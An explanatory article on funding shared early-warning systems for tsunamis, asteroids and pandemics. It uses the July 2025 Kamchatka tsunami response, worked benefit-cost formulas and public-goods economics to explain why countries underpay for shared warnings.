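# Funding shared early-warning systems for catastrophic risk

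## What a shared early-warning system is

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, data exchange, analysis and alerts used to detect a danger and warn people in time to act. Countries share such a system when they rely on the same sensors or forecasts, whoever pays for them. Governments and scientific agencies run shared systems for tsunamis, asteroids and disease outbreaks. A country that contributes nothing can usually still get the warnings, which makes these systems harder to fund. Tsunami warning is the easiest to follow from beginning to end because the whole sequence takes about a day and the agencies log every step.

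### The Kamchatka tsunami of July 2025

At 23:24 Coordinated Universal Time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake ruptured the sea floor off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. Just under ten minutes later, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025). The centre is a US government office in Honolulu that sends forecasts to countries around the Pacific. The message put the magnitude at 8.0 and warned that dangerous waves could reach parts of Russia and Japan within three hours. It did not yet include wave heights.

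The first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude was too low. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, says this is common in the first analysis of a very large earthquake, and estimates that the early figures understated this one by at least a factor of ten. (The scale is logarithmic, so an 8.8 earthquake releases about sixteen times as much energy as an 8.0.) Better information came from pressure sensors on the deep-ocean seabed, which send readings to moored buoys that relay them by satellite to the warning centres. The wave reached the first sensor after 26 minutes, according to WDRB's *Article from NOAA*, a Louisville broadcaster's reprint of the agency's own account. Software at the centres compares the readings with tsunamis that researchers have simulated in advance, finds the source that fits best, and computes when the wave will reach each stretch of coast and how high it will be.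 NOAA's researchers had readings from three sensors within about an hour and a final estimate of the source after an hour and a half.

Foreign governments got their forecasts on a slightly different timetable, according to *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* by the centre's director, Chip McCreery. The first forecast of wave heights, for the northwest Pacific, left Honolulu 51 minutes after the earthquake, and a forecast for the whole ocean followed at 1 hour 42 minutes. The centre also issues Hawaii's official alerts. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* lists a tsunami watch within about ten minutes, a full warning at 1 hour 18 minutes and the first waves at 5 hours 45 minutes, so Hawaii had more than four hours between the warning and the first waves. The highest gauge reading there was 1.74 metres.

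In Sendai, Japan, drones were broadcasting evacuation orders at 8.37 a.m. local time. UN News (2025) says this was two minutes after the earthquake, but the clock times show a gap of twelve minutes. PreventionWeb, a disaster-reduction site, reports over 1.9 million evacuees in Japan. DW (2025) reports an estimated 1.4 million in Chile, where waves on the north coast measured about 60 centimetres and the authorities heard of no damage. Vasily Titov, who models tsunamis for NOAA, says in the account WDRB reprinted that this was the first tsunami on this ocean-wide scale that did not directly kill anyone. He gives the forecast part of the credit, but says forecasters also got a bit lucky because the main force of the wave missed populated coasts.

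### The parts of a system, and who can share them

Early warning involves sensors, data exchange, analysis, an alert and a response, in that order. The response is outside the warning system itself, but it determines whether the warning does any good. Countries can share some of these parts much more easily than others.

A tsunami sensor usually belongs to one government, but its readings are useful wherever the wave goes next. The United States and its partners now keep more than 70 deep-ocean buoys, up from 50 in 2011, according to NOAA. Tide gauges provide similar readings nearer land. NOAA reports that gauges at Amchitka and Adak, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, let warning centres update their forecasts while one tsunami was still crossing the ocean.

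Data exchange is inherently shared because it requires at least two parties. National weather services collect much of the tsunami data and send it over the telecommunication system of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, according to WMO's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific* (2025).

Countries can analyse the data themselves or rely on a shared centre's analysis. In July 2025, Russia, Japan, the United States and Chile issued warnings based on their own forecasts, while the Cook Islands, Ecuador, French Polynesia, Papua New Guinea and Tonga relied on forecasts from the Pacific centre and its Japanese-run counterpart for the northwest Pacific. These lists come from the *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025) of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), the UNESCO body that coordinates tsunami warning.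 New Zealand's approach was in between. Eight minutes after the earthquake, GeoNet, the country's hazard-monitoring service, had its own magnitude estimate of 8.5, which was more accurate than the figure in the Pacific centre's first message, but it still needed the North Pacific buoys to confirm its suspicions.

Each country still decides for itself whether to issue an alert. Each of the Pacific centre's threat messages opens with a notice that it is for information only and that national authorities will determine the level of alert. One reason is sovereignty. Another is that an evacuation order stops work, fills roads and can turn out to be unnecessary, and the country that gives the order bears all of those consequences. An office in Honolulu could hardly decide for Chile's government whether to move 1.4 million people.

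Response is even more local. Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian coastal town south of Kamchatka, sounded its sirens and got 2,700 people to higher ground before waves of up to five metres flooded the port and a fish factory, and nobody died. *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), attributes this to years of spending on warning, drills and sturdy infrastructure. Those sirens and drills do not help Ecuador. The shared forecast could not have done much for the nearest coasts either, because the waves reach them too soon. The Pacific centre's first message predicted that the wave would reach the city of Petropavlovsk 33 minutes after the earthquake, well before the centre could provide any wave heights. The 2018 tsunami at Palu Bay, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, was a local one of this kind. Indonesia had a warning system by then,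 but WMO describes serious gaps in how quickly it detected and communicated the danger.

### What the systems watch for

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that could kill thousands of people or more and overwhelm the places it strikes. Such events are usually unlikely in any one year, which is part of why budgets for them come under pressure. The standard example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. University of Edinburgh's *Pacific tsunami shows the power of early warning systems* puts the toll at about 230,000 deaths, some as far away as Somalia, in an ocean that had no warning system. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers a narrower class of threats, those that could harm human life across the planet. These include a large asteroid or a severe pandemic, but not a tsunami, which is a regional catastrophe.

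**Tsunami warning** uses seismometers, seabed sensors and tide gauges to forecast which coasts a wave will hit, and when. The equipment is fairly cheap in total, though each piece is expensive. About ten years after the 2004 tsunami, PBS reported that a deep-ocean buoy cost $1 million and that the world had only seven in 2004, three of them working. At that old price, the 70 or so buoys now in the water would cost around $70 million to buy. Maintenance and forecasters' salaries are additional annual costs.

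**Asteroid surveys** search the sky for objects whose orbits pass near the Earth and calculate whether any could hit. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that astronomers have found over 39,000 of these objects since the 1990s, including more than 96 per cent of the estimated number over a kilometre across, which could threaten civilisation. The surveys are much less complete for smaller objects, and one 50 to 140 metres across could still destroy a city.

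The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of the arrangements. A telescope in Chile, operated by the University of Hawaii and searching on behalf of the US space agency NASA, reported it on 27 December 2024. Observatories around the world sent follow-up measurements to a common clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and three separate computing centres worked out the orbit. By 29 January 2025 the probability of an impact in December 2032 had reached 1.3 per cent. That exceeded the 1 per cent threshold for international notification, so the UN's space office notified every member state. The probability peaked at 3.1 per cent, then fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February as more observations narrowed the orbit. The places under the possible impact track included northern South America, Africa and South Asia, but not the United States, whose space agency had commissioned the search.

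**Pandemic surveillance** is the search for signs of unusual illness in reports from clinics and laboratories, and increasingly in sewage and the genetic sequences of viruses. Local health workers usually see the first cases. Their government must then tell other governments, mostly through the World Health Organization (WHO), under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. Ordinary national health services make up far more of this system than of asteroid or tsunami warning systems, so it is harder to tell which health spending counts as spending on the warning system.

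### How far a warning is a public good

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one user can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning the provider cannot easily keep non-payers out. On McCreery's timetable, the wave was due in Palau, a small island state in the western Pacific, 6 hours 47 minutes after the earthquake, so the forecast in the centre's second message gave Palau almost six hours to prepare. The forecast was non-rival because Palau's use of it took nothing away from Japan or Hawaii, and adding one more country to the distribution list costs next to nothing. It was non-excludable in practice because, to keep Palau out, the centre would have had to hide the forecast from Palau's officials and from anyone who might telephone them, while telling the rest of the Pacific. LIRNEasia (2005), a policy think tank that was advising on a warning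 system for Sri Lanka just after the 2004 tsunami, classed an all-hazards system as a public good on these two grounds, noting that users could not be excluded "without significant effort".

That qualification matters because rivalry and excludability are independent of each other, a point Machoň (2017), in *Global Public Goods*, takes from the earlier economics literature. A warning is always more or less non-rival, but whether it is excludable depends on what people choose to do with it. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, allows for goods that are only partly rival and partly excludable, and warnings fit that looser definition better than the strict one.

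A government that detects an outbreak can exclude other countries from the warning by keeping the data to itself. A company can also build a paid service on top of free data. Samoa bought insurance of this sort from the regional insurer PCRIC. According to Temblor's *2025 Kamchatka tsunami triggered rapid insurance payout in the South Pacific*, the Pacific centre's threat message triggers the payout, so nobody has to inspect the damage first. Any country can read the message for free, but only a policyholder gets the money. A forecaster could similarly sell faster or more detailed alerts to subscribers, which would make the free version less valuable by comparison.

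The most common limit on a shared system is each country's ability to receive a warning and pass it on. A message that reaches a capital at night does little good if no one is on duty, or if the coastal villages have no sirens. UN News reports that one person in three still lacks adequate early warning, mostly in the poorest countries and small island states. Knowledge Ecology International's *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* includes an official definition that separates final public goods, which are outcomes such as the eradication of polio, from intermediate ones that contribute to them. A warning is an intermediate good because it helps people reach high ground before a wave arrives, but each country still has to supply the other things they need, such as duty staff and sirens.

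Public goods also differ in how far their benefits reach. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count this "spillover range" among the four defining properties of a global public good, alongside non-rivalry, non-excludability and how separate contributions combine into a total. By Machoň's definitions, a national public good benefits only one country, a regional one also benefits neighbouring countries, and a global one is open to every government and population, including future generations. Sendai's drones are a national good. The Pacific tsunami system, with 46 member states, is a regional one, as is the Indian Ocean system, which 27 countries have joined since 2004. Asteroid surveys are a global good. An impact of one of the more likely sizes would be local, but nobody knows in advance where it would happen, so every country has an interest in the search. Disease surveillance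 is also a global good, and WHO lists it among the public goods for health.

Reach matters for funding because a national government can tax the people who benefit from a national good, but no authority can tax the beneficiaries of a global one. Operators of a global good mostly have to ask for contributions, which invites free riding, where someone benefits from a good without paying towards it. Free riding need not involve bad faith, since finance ministers may notice that the data will arrive whether or not their country pays.

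Governments use the Global Earth Observation System of Systems to pool satellite and other environmental data for purposes that include disaster warning. Access is free for non-commercial use, and voluntary contributions go into a trust fund. Machoň found that only 21 UN member states and the European Commission contributed between 2006 and 2015, while the other 172 member states gave nothing. Yearly receipts ranged from 92,100 Swiss francs in 2013 to about 4.9 million in 2014.

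The figure of 172 somewhat overstates the free riding, although most states paid nothing even after generous corrections. It counts only money, so a state that supplied data but no money would still be among the 172. It also lists the European Commission as a separate payer, although EU members finance the Commission's budget. The EU had 28 members by 2015, and at least one of the 21 paying states (Mexico) was not a member, so at least eight of the 172 had paid through the EU budget.

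Easy riding is paying something, but too little, and it is harder to spot than paying nothing. Mexico gave 7,720 francs over the decade, the smallest sum of any contributor. Whether that was too little depends on how much the data were worth to Mexico, and a government that pays voluntarily has no reason to disclose that figure.

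## What a warning is worth

Whether a country pays too little for a shared system depends on what the system is worth. Its value is the loss people avoid by acting early on its warnings, minus what they spend reacting to false alarms.

### The value of a system in an average year

For one kind of catastrophe, the yearly value is

value = p × d × L × r − F

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe in a given year, d is the chance that the system detects it in time, L is the loss without a warning, r is the share of that loss that early action avoids, and F is the yearly cost of false alarms. The system is worth running if this value exceeds its running cost. The formula adds up the benefit to people in all countries.

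Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year. If an early-warning system detects half of such outbreaks in time, and early action then cuts the loss by 20 per cent, the system avoids an average of $10 billion a year. Subtracting $1 billion for false alarms leaves $9 billion, compared with a running cost of $2 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, but the $10 trillion loss is not exaggerated. Archer, Lee and colleagues estimate in *Early Outbreak Detection and Control, and Prepandemic Preparedness* that COVID-19 cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars.

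The result is sensitive to the other inputs, as the table shows (in billions of dollars a year).

| Change to the example | Loss avoided | False alarms | Value | After running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Detection falls to 25% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection falls to 15% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Early action cuts losses by only 6% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No response capacity | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
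| False alarms cost $5 billion | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection rises to 60%, false alarms to $4 billion | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In the original example, raising detection by one percentage point is worth $200 million a year, while cutting losses by another point is worth $500 million. The four factors are multiplied, so adding a point to the smaller percentage makes a bigger proportional difference. Detection should also count only what the system adds. Doctors would eventually notice a pandemic without it, and a government that sees the first cases may not report them.

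With no response capacity, the value is negative even before subtracting the running cost. That row assumes that people still react to alarms, for instance by cancelling travel, without reducing the harm. If they ignored every alarm, false alarms would cost nothing and the only loss would be the $2 billion running cost.

Operators can usually detect more real events by lowering the alarm threshold, but they will then raise more false alarms. In the last row, ten extra points of detection are worth $2 billion and the additional false alarms cost $3 billion, so the more sensitive system is worse.

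False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to later warnings. In *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries* (2012), Hallegatte pointed out that New Orleans had evacuated unnecessarily for hurricanes in 1998 and 2004, which made it harder to persuade residents to leave before Katrina. If such mistrust halved the reduction in losses in the example, from 20 to 10 per cent, it would add $5 billion a year in losses, five times the direct cost of the false alarms.

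### Estimates for storms and floods

Hallegatte, a World Bank economist, estimated that raising weather services and warnings in developing countries to a European standard would bring benefits of between $4 billion and $35.5 billion a year, at a cost of about $1 billion a year.

Most of that benefit, between $3 billion and $30 billion, is the value of everyday forecasts to farmers, power companies and other businesses, assuming that forecasts raise output in weather-sensitive industries by 0.1 to 1 per cent. Avoided disaster losses come to between $1 billion and $5.5 billion, so the ratio for disaster warning alone is between roughly 1 and 5.5. Counting both benefits is fair because the same stations and forecasters produce them. But the higher ratio is a poor guide to the value of a system that monitors only rare events, such as an asteroid survey, because it produces no everyday forecasts.

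The disaster figures are modelled. For property damage, Hallegatte started from an estimate that floods cost Europe about €4 billion a year. His low estimate assumes that forecasters predict half of the floods and that warnings reduce losses by 10 per cent, which gives €200 million a year in avoided losses. His high estimate assumes three-quarters and 50 per cent, which gives €1.5 billion. He made a similar calculation for storms, expressed the total as a share of European GDP, and applied that share to developing countries after subtracting the benefits he assumed they already had. This calculation follows the simple formula, with historical losses in place of p × L, but omits F. He acknowledges that the flood estimate ignores the cost of false alarms, which matters when a large area has to evacuate.

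Weather disasters killed about 43,000 people a year in developing countries between 1970 and 2011, or 7.5 per million inhabitants. Hallegatte also assumed that better warning and evacuation would reduce this to 4 per million, and reported that this would save 23,000 lives a year. His inputs give about 20,000, and 23,000 is roughly the number who would still die. The value he put on each life matters much more than this error. He used $30,000 to $150,000, following the guidelines of the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending aid money. At the €1 million per life that he cites from French transport planning, saving 20,000 lives a year would be worth €20 billion, several times his highest annual figure for all avoided disaster losses.

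For the costs, he assumed $50 million per country over five years for 80 countries, which is $800 million a year, plus up to $200 million for training. These costs are low because the satellites and global forecasting models already exist and richer countries pay for them. The ratio therefore measures the return on connecting a country to a shared system, and the return on building that system could be quite different.

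Some of his evidence is closer to measurement. Researchers who surveyed people after the 2002 floods on the Elbe and Danube found that 31 per cent of residents in the flooded areas had taken preventive measures. Of those who had taken none, 65 per cent said they had heard too late. In Saxony, 45 per cent of businesses did not get the warning directly from the authorities, although it went out 20 hours before the flood. Almost 70 per cent took emergency measures anyway, often because of informal contacts.

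The money this saved is harder to estimate. Hallegatte cites one estimate that warnings reduced flood costs by only 6 per cent, which would be just enough for the worked example to break even. Other estimates are near 35 per cent with more than 36 hours' notice, and above 50 per cent with 48 hours. The length of notice probably explains some of the gap, so d and r are not really separate, since people can avoid more of the loss when the threat is detected earlier.

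Deaths are easier to count than avoided damage. In Bangladesh, Cyclone Gorky killed more than 140,000 people in 1991, while Sidr, a similar storm, killed about 3,400 in 2007. Between the two storms, the country improved its forecasts and doubled the number of volunteers who spread warnings. More than 85 per cent of households knew about the warning for Sidr, compared with 60 per cent for Gorky, and 3.2 million people evacuated before Sidr. These figures do not isolate the effect of the warning, because many of the evacuees also needed a shelter to go to.

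Benefit-cost ratios vary enormously between individual projects. Hallegatte reports nine case studies from Asia with ratios from 0.93 to more than 500, only one of them below 1. He also warns that research on everyday forecasts may be biased, because the published studies are the ones that find a significant benefit, and the same could be true here. In *Natural disasters*, another paper in the Copenhagen Consensus debate, Noy argues that early warning also has large benefit-cost ratios for rare, catastrophic storms and earthquakes. He recommends a global fund that would give governments incentives to set up warning systems, with attention to local circumstances.

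### Estimates for disease surveillance

The evidence on disease surveillance is much thinner. *Strategic Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness* (Fan, Smitham and colleagues, 2023), written for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, reviewed studies of four ways to watch for respiratory infections: laboratory networks, a sample of clinics that report regularly, compulsory reporting of listed diseases, and alerts from health workers. The reviewers found 262 papers and summarised 25. Few of these included costs, and they measured effectiveness too differently for the reviewers to compare the methods easily. De Vries, Koopmans and colleagues argued in *The economics of improving global infectious disease surveillance* that economists lacked even a framework for cost-effectiveness analysis suited to surveillance.

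Many estimates exist of the cost of pandemic preparedness as a whole. Those collected by Fan and colleagues include $1.6 billion a year to improve capacities in 139 low- and middle-income countries and $43 billion a year for a wider package that includes research and development. The World Bank and WHO estimated a gap of $10.5 billion a year in international finance for the most urgent needs. All of these are budget models, and they differ partly because they cover different things.

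If the system in the worked example cost $10.5 billion to run instead of $2 billion, it would lose money. That comparison is a little unfair because preparedness money also pays for the response. The higher spending would pay for itself if it cut losses by just over 23 per cent instead of 20.

The best observational evidence is on Ebola. Archer and colleagues looked at twelve outbreaks detected between 2013 and 2022. Health authorities confirmed nine within 33 days, and all nine stayed below 150 cases. The outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 took 93 days to confirm and reached 3,470 cases. The West African outbreak took 110 days, reached 28,610 cases and cost international donors at least $1.8 billion.

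This comparison of real outbreaks probably overstates what faster detection alone would achieve, because conflict and weak health services delay the first diagnosis and also make an outbreak harder to stop after it is detected. Twelve outbreaks are too few to separate those effects.

The value of a successful warning is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the epidemic it prevented. Health agencies increasingly measure speed instead. Under the "7-1-7" target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete its early response within another seven. This is a practical way to track detection and response, but it does not estimate the value of either.

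Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could help laboratories find pathogens that no standard test targets. *Surveillance for Emerging and Reemerging Pathogens Using Pathogen Agnostic Metagenomic Sequencing*, a study of US federal agencies, notes that this takes large investments in equipment and in networks of clinicians, laboratory scientists and bioinformaticians. The formula can at least give a maximum price for such a network. In the worked example, one that raised timely detection from 50 to 55 per cent would be worth up to $1 billion a year, provided it caused no extra false alarms. The difficult part is estimating how many percentage points it would add.

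### Information about which precautions to buy

Warning systems also produce information that is useful when there is no emergency. An asteroid survey may never find an object on course for Earth, but its results help governments decide how much to spend on deflecting one. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) offers a way to value such information about global catastrophic risks (GCRs), but its method applies to research done before choosing precautions, not to alerts during an emergency.

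Economists usually value information by how much it would improve a decision. For catastrophes, that normally requires putting a price on the harm, and the published estimates Barrett cites for the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He avoids having to set a price by measuring how much each precaution reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar.

Suppose the best option today costs $10 billion and would reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe by two in a million. Research then identifies another $10 billion option that would reduce it by three in a million. At the old rate, a reduction of three in a million would have cost $15 billion, so it would have been worth paying up to $5 billion for the research. In symbols, the value is

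E[c₀ × (R₁ / R₀) − c₁]

where c₀ and R₀ are the cost and risk reduction of the best option before the research, c₁ and R₁ are the same quantities afterwards, and E is the average over everything the research might find.

Barrett illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. The two possible precautions are tracking and deflecting asteroids for $7.5 billion over 30 years, or storing a year's food for everyone for $1.8 trillion. If the analysis includes nuclear war, food storage reduces more risk per dollar on average, and perfect information would be worth $2 billion. If it leaves nuclear war out, asteroid tracking almost certainly reduces more risk per dollar, and perfect information would be worth only $400 million. The results come from 10,000 simulated draws, and many of the inputs are loose guesses, such as a yearly probability of nuclear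 war between zero and one in a thousand. Both values for perfect information are upper limits on what research is worth, because real research leaves some uncertainty.

The method lets an analyst drop L from the simple formula, which helps when nobody can agree on a figure for the loss. But without L, the analyst can't tell whether any of the options is worth the money. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar can also hide differences in scale. When Barrett's model leaves out nuclear war, asteroid tracking ranks far above food storage, although food storage would remove more than ten times as much risk in total.

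### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The simple formula treats each catastrophe as if it were the only one. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give the wrong answer even when every estimate is correct.

In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both today and later. Society would be willing to pay 40 per cent for each, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

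Suppose welfare in each period equals minus one divided by consumption, a standard way to represent losses hurting more as people get poorer. Consumption today is 1. If society does nothing, consumption later falls to a quarter, and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it averts one catastrophe, consumption is 0.65 today and 0.325 later, and welfare improves to −4.62. If it averts both, consumption is about 0.42 in both periods, and welfare is −4.73. Averting both is better than doing nothing, but averting just one is best. After society gives up 35 per cent of its consumption for the first project, giving up another 35 per cent of what remains hurts more.

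Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add but costs multiply", with both measured as welfare. So society cannot simply start with the best project and work down the list. In another of their examples, the best single project costs a third of consumption, and two smaller ones cost a fifth each. Doing all three is better than doing only the largest, but doing only the two smaller ones is best. The only sure way to find the best set of projects is to compare every possible combination.

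A warning system that costs $2 billion a year is far too small for this to matter much. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary rule works for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there are not too many of them. Responding to a warning can cost much more. They roughly guess that averting a major pandemic would cost 2 per cent of GDP, which would cover identifying and isolating infected people and producing vaccines quickly. If a government counts on a response of that size when it values a warning, it has to weigh that response against its other large projects.

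Other catastrophes can also make a warning more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 33 per cent of consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40 per cent if it also faced the other. This is because a poorer society values each remaining dollar more. The simple formula leaves this out, counting a dollar saved during a catastrophe the same as a dollar spent in a normal year. With the same welfare function, if a pandemic reduced consumption by a fifth, an extra dollar during it would be worth about 1.56 times as much as one beforehand, so the $10 billion of avoided losses in the worked example would be an underestimate.

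The choice among large projects also depends on how strongly society dislikes severe losses. Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert five of them, including bioterrorism and storms, but not a climate catastrophe. With higher risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe and accept the risk of bioterrorism and storms. In both cases, it should avert a major pandemic. Martin and Pindyck assume a 2 per cent yearly chance of one, with a welfare loss equivalent to a 17.5 per cent fall in consumption, and they describe such inputs as speculative.

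## Why each beneficiary pays too little

A government bears the full cost of what it pays towards a shared warning system but gets only part of the benefit. The pandemic system in the worked example is worth $9 billion a year and costs $2 billion, but no single government receives the full $9 billion.

*Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares buying a $100 pair of jeans with paying $100 towards deflecting an asteroid. The buyer gets the jeans, but the donor gets nothing extra, because other people have either paid enough to deflect the asteroid anyway or paid so little that another $100 will not help. This fairly describes one person among billions, but governments are far fewer and some are very large, so one government's payment can decide whether a system exists. Governments still tend to pay too little, though the size of the shortfall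 varies enormously.

### The efficient level and the voluntary equilibrium

The efficient level of a public good is the amount at which the benefits of one more unit, added over all beneficiaries, equal its cost. The benefits add up because a forecast that helps Chile can also help Japan. If G is total spending and MBᵢ is what country i gains from the last dollar of it, the efficient level satisfies

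MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = 1

This is Samuelson's condition, named after the American economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954 and traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

A government acting alone looks only at its own term in that sum. In the voluntary equilibrium, where each party pays only what serves its own interest given what the others pay, every contributing country satisfies

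MBᵢ = 1

and a country that would gain less than a dollar from the next dollar pays nothing.

Suppose n identical countries each gain 2b√G from total spending G, where b measures how much they value warnings. The last dollar spent is then worth b/√G to each country. Spending is efficient when that dollar is worth one dollar to all the countries combined (Samuelson's condition), so nb/√G = 1 and G = n²b². When contributions are voluntary, each country counts only its own benefit, so in equilibrium b/√G = 1 and G is only b².

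With ten countries, voluntary spending is therefore 1 per cent of the efficient level. If b² is $20 million, the countries together spend $20 million a year when they should spend $2 billion. The loss in net benefit is proportionally smaller, because the first dollars do the most good. At $20 million, the ten countries together gain $380 million after costs, which is 19 per cent of the $2 billion they would gain at the efficient level.

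The equilibrium fixes the total but not who pays it. Each country could give $2 million, or one could give the whole $20 million. Either way, another dollar would bring each country only a dollar's worth of benefit, so no country has a reason to add more.

Now suppose each country's benefit is b·ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last dollar is worth b/G to each country, so the efficient level is nb, but countries voluntarily spend only b in total. That is 1/n of the efficient level, or 10 per cent for ten countries. If b is $20 million, they again spend $20 million, but the efficient level is only $200 million.

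Both examples have the same number of countries, with the same incentive to let others pay, but extra spending loses its value faster on the logarithmic curve. To reduce the value of the last dollar to a tenth, spending has to rise a hundredfold on the square-root curve but only tenfold on the logarithmic one. An analyst can therefore tell little about how underfunded a system is from the number of beneficiaries alone, and also has to know what the next dollar would buy. Tsunami detection may be closer to its efficient level than disease surveillance, because an ocean needs a limited number of buoys, while there is nearly always another clinic or laboratory to connect.

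Samuelson's condition also assumes that raising a dollar costs society exactly a dollar. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the rule holds when taxes do not distort people's choices, but real taxes usually distort them. A simple correction is to assume that each dollar of tax costs society $1.25, which lowers the efficient level in the square-root example from $2 billion to $1.28 billion. But governments that pay voluntarily raise their money through the same taxes, so their total also falls, to $12.8 million, which is still 1 per cent of the efficient level.

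A government cannot get its money back after it buys a sensor, but uncertainty and irreversible spending do not always make free riding worse. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (Ferrari, Riedel and Steg, 2018) solves one case exactly, in which identical contributors face random prices. The contributors spend too little, as usual, but neither the uncertainty nor the irreversibility changes the degree of free riding. The result does not cover uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen.

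*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows that voluntary spending on several public goods is typically both too low and poorly divided among them. Governments could therefore neglect asteroids relative to tsunamis even if they spent a respectable sum on warnings overall.

All of this assumes that warning is a summation good, meaning that its level is the total of all contributions. For some parts of a system, the largest or smallest contribution matters more than the total, which changes the incentives.

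### A system that works only when complete

Suppose instead that the $2 billion system yields its $9 billion a year in benefits only if countries fund all of it, because half a system gives no usable warnings. This makes it a threshold good, which yields nothing until contributions reach a minimum. One large country receives 25 per cent of the benefit, and 75 small countries receive 1 per cent each.

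The large country gains $2.25 billion from the system, $250 million more than the system costs, so it will build it alone. The small countries each get $90 million of benefit without paying. The world still gets the whole system, so it loses nothing from their free riding, though some people would call it unfair.

This arrangement fails, though, if every government counts only half of its benefit, perhaps because ministers expect to leave office before the next pandemic. The large country then values the system at $1.125 billion and does not build it. No other government can afford to build it alone, even though the halved benefits add up to $4.5 billion, more than twice the cost.

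The large country and 20 small ones could barely cover the $2 billion cost together. The large country values the system at $1.125 billion and each small one values it at $45 million, for a total of $2.025 billion. With only 19 small countries, the group would be $20 million short. If the large country paid its full $1.125 billion, each of the 20 small ones would have to pay $43.75 million, leaving it $1.25 million better off. Each of the 55 small countries outside the group would pay nothing and be $45 million better off, so every small country wants the group to form without it.

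A small country that has already joined has a good reason to stay if no other country would take its place, because its departure would bring down the system and cost it the $1.25 million. The textbook's comparison with jeans leaves out cases like this, where one payment decides the outcome. But nobody paying is also a stable outcome, because no country can gain by paying alone. A government that expects others to form the group will wait, and if enough governments do this, the group never forms. Pledges conditional on other countries' pledges are meant to solve this problem.

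### Why the largest country pays most

In the all-or-nothing example, the large country paid the entire cost for a quarter of the benefit. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) argued that a less extreme version of this happens in most organisations of independent countries. Its main example was NATO, the Western military alliance, which provides its members with a public good by deterring a common enemy.

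"An Economic Theory of Alliances" describes two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs but value defence differently. As an illustration, suppose x billion dollars of defence is worth 2b√x billion dollars to an ally, where b is 2 for Big and 1 for Little. Alone, Big would spend $4 billion and Little $1 billion. Once they are allies, Little benefits from Big's $4 billion, and another dollar of defence would be worth only 50 cents to it, so it spends nothing. Big gets two-thirds of the benefit but pays the whole cost. Its $4 billion is also less than the $9 billion that would be efficient for the two allies together.

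Little spends nothing only because this version ignores what each country has left for other purposes. In practice, Big becomes less willing to spend as it gives up more of its income, and Little can afford to contribute something. Olson and Zeckhauser found that, even allowing for this, the burden is still uneven. If Big is twice Little's size but otherwise identical, and they pay in proportion to size, Big values an extra unit of defence twice as much as Little does, so either Big will want to spend more or Little will want to spend less.

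A large country also cannot easily get others to pay by threatening to withdraw. It would lose the most, so the threat is not very credible. The United States could hardly close the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center to make other countries pay, since the same office issues Hawaii's alerts.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The correlation between the ranking by economic size and the ranking by share spent was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. This was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on a few countries. The correlation falls to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal.

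Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share of it, 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that it was using troops against the independence movement in Angola, which was of no concern to the alliance. A country will spend more when the spending also brings it private benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that a little suspicion among allies could strengthen an alliance, because each ally would then have its own reasons to keep an army.

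Their other tests had mixed results. In 1961, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full United Nations dues, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members. For foreign aid, the correlation between national income and the share of income given was 0.77 in one set of data and 0.44 in another, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

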